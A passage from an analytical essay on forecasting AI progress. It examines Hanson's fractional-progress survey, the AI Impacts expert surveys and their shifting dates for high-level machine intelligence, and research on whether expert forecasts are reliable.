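Melanie Mitchell gave the answer on analogical reasoning. Timothy Meese, who studies the first stages of seeing in people, gave the one on early vision, so it measures progress in understanding human vision. It doesn't show that computer vision had come only 5 per cent of the way by 2014, when neural networks had already transformed the field.

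AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, based on the answers Hanson collected. This is the figure implied by an answer of 5 per cent given in 2012. AI Impacts applied the same method to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got much shorter times. The median was 36 years for all 107 usable answers, 24 for people with less than ten years in their subfield, 86 for those with at least ten years, and 142 for those with at least twenty, like the people Hanson asked.

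Experience therefore explains part of the gap, although only eight people in the 2016 survey had worked in their subfield for twenty years. Newer researchers may have estimated faster progress because most of it was recent. Someone who started in 2010 averaged the fast years over a short career, while someone who started in 1990 averaged them with two slow decades. Beginners may also overrate what they have seen. In the 2016 survey, people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for reaching human level than people who answered for a narrow subfield, which is odd because the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

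### What a constant rate leaves out

Dividing twenty years by a percentage assumes that each further percentage point takes as long as the last, which is a strange assumption if progress depends on something that grows exponentially. Suppose someone wants a million dollars and has $1,000 in savings, which grows by 10 per cent a year. After 48 years she has about $100,000, a tenth of the target. At a constant rate, the rest would take more than 400 years, but with compound growth it takes only another 24.

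The computing available to AI researchers rose about a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's survey. A forecast that AI will keep the same pace for another 372 years assumes that this growth will continue too. At the historical rates of economic growth and falling chip prices, the largest training run would by then use about 10<sup>76</sup> operations, compared with about 10<sup>41</sup> in Cotra's anchor for the whole of evolution. Physical limits would end the growth long before that, but AI would still need centuries of it only if engineers were many orders of magnitude less efficient than natural selection.

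The objection strongly undermines the figure of 372 years but gives much less support to any particular earlier date. As with Cotra's forecast, the wait could be long if researchers lack an idea rather than computing power. Growth could also slow before it produces what they need. The percentages given for progress toward human ability are only impressions, so nobody knows whether they should rise in a straight line, a curve or a series of jumps.

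Claire Cardie's answer of 20 per cent in 2013 implied that language processing would reach human level in about 2093, and Henry Kautz's 10 per cent in 2016 implied about 2196. In 2014 the AI researcher Peter Norvig agreed that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable, but thought there was still far to go in answering deeper questions. By 2023 GPT-4 was answering such questions in fluent prose, and some researchers now regard language as essentially solved. Even on a stricter view, language processing covered most of the remaining distance to human level in about a decade.

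Aaron Dollar estimated that grasping had progressed by under 1 per cent in twenty years. It has improved faster since 2014, as V-JEPA 2 and the laundry-folding robots show. At Dollar's rate, robots in 2026 would grasp almost no better than they did in 2014. Grasping is still well short of human level, which language has largely reached.

The researchers ranked the two fields correctly, but assuming a constant rate of progress gave wrong forecasts in both. A forecaster would have done better to ask whether progress was speeding up. Dollar and Kautz both said it was, as did Jeff Legault for robotics as a whole. AI Impacts recorded nine people's views on this question. Four saw acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. The sample is far too small to show that such reports are reliable, and a forecaster who knew only that progress was accelerating couldn't have told that language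 was about to pull so far ahead.

### Physical and mental milestones

AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of researchers when machines will reach particular milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, from 2016. The date in the table below is the year by which the median answer gave a 50 per cent chance that the milestone would be technically possible, even if no company sold the technology.

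| Task | Date expected in 2016 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | About 2022 | Late: robots fold laundry, but apparently not at that speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | Apparently late |
| Write a high-school essay that would earn a good mark | About 2026 | Early, by about three years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Very early |

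The respondents expected robots to fold shirts almost thirty years before programs could compete with the best students in the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest. The result on FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are closer to research than to student contests, suggests that programs reached the mathematics milestone first or at about the same time. The comparison isn't exact, because FrontierMath problems have answers a computer can check, whereas Putnam entrants write proofs. Vision and robot control had seemed nearly ready for laundry, while the mathematics had seemed to need general intelligence.

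A separate survey in 2019 produced worse forecasts for physical tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that its respondents expected many milestones sooner than people had in 2016, including a robot that could assemble any LEGO set and a program that could compose a Top-40 song. Since then, programs have improved much faster at making music than robots have at assembling LEGO.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions stayed nearly identical, which makes changes between rounds easier to interpret. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, creating a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and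 fine-tuning a language model without help. All three tasks require only software. Given how much code AI now writes for the companies that develop it, the website and language model milestones will probably turn out to have been reached earlier than forecast.

The latest round took place in December 2024 and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a more demanding standard than general intelligence, because it includes physical work and cost. The year by which researchers gave it a 50 per cent chance changed as follows:

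| Survey | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Researchers' forecast date for machines that can do everything, including housework and surgery, barely moved for six years and then came forward by twelve years in a single year. The 2023 survey was the first since ChatGPT had shown the public what language models could do. The timing doesn't prove that language models caused the change, but there was no comparable advance in robot hands that year. Researchers apparently changed their forecast for physical work because of progress on desk work. This reverses the inference from robots to thinking, but it needs the same evidence that gains in one field carry over to the other.

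Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey vary more with the wording of the question than from one round to the next. In 2024, researchers' estimates put the 50 per cent date for machines being able to automate every task at 2042, and the date for every occupation at 2098. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation is made of tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap. A forecaster who quotes 2042 without mentioning 2098 is using the survey selectively.

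The dates also depend on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. This may be why some sources give the 2016 survey's date as 2056, the median of the individual answers, and others give it as 2061.

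The respondents also do not represent everyone who works on AI. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts used 1,580 of the replies. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences where those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

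### Whether expertise helps

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh looked at AI predictions more generally. They concluded that dates from experts are unreliable and that experts tend to be overconfident. The predicted dates ranged widely and showed no sign of converging, and experts' predictions did not visibly differ from those of non-experts.

That last finding, from an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sotala, rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that their published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The column they had used seems to have recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, for example by a model or a philosophical argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that experts know no more than anyone else. The mistake doesn't show that experts predict AI well,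 though, and the wide spread of predicted dates is still a reason for doubt.

The case studies in the 2014 paper don't depend on those data. One concerns the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers proposed that a small group could make significant progress on intelligent machines in one summer. They were leading scientists with a definite plan, and Armstrong and colleagues think their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, but it was very wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider hostile to the field, saw the weaknesses of its early methods much more clearly. He also misjudged chess, so his success doesn't mean that outsiders or sceptics generally forecast better, but it does show how hard it is to identify good forecasters by their credentials.

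The paper places more confidence in forecasts from an explicit model than in an expert's unaided judgement. It also discusses forecasters who group several cases together and assume a new one will follow the same trend. This can improve accuracy in some fields, but people who apply it to AI rarely justify the grouping. The paper suggests imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived.

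The order in which machines gain abilities seems to depend partly on what data is available, so it isn't fixed. If people had never put billions of pages of text on the internet, language models would have had much less to learn from, and robots might have learned to fold laundry before programs could write essays. If engineers had found a cheap way to record touch in the 1990s, robot hands might be far better now. It would therefore be rash to replace Moravec's sequence with the opposite rule, that thinking always comes before moving.

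A table of famous forecasts can't show how well this kind of reasoning works. People remember the perceptron forecast because it was so wrong, and a dull prediction from 1958 that came true would probably have been forgotten. Several forecasts on both sides are too vague to be proved wrong. The collections are also limited, since Armstrong and colleagues chose five well-known predictions for close study, Hanson asked people he happened to meet, and Brooks judges his own predictions. Analogies have often misled forecasters, but none of these collections compares forecasts by analogy with those that other people made at the same time by other methods, so we can't tell whether another method would have misled them less.
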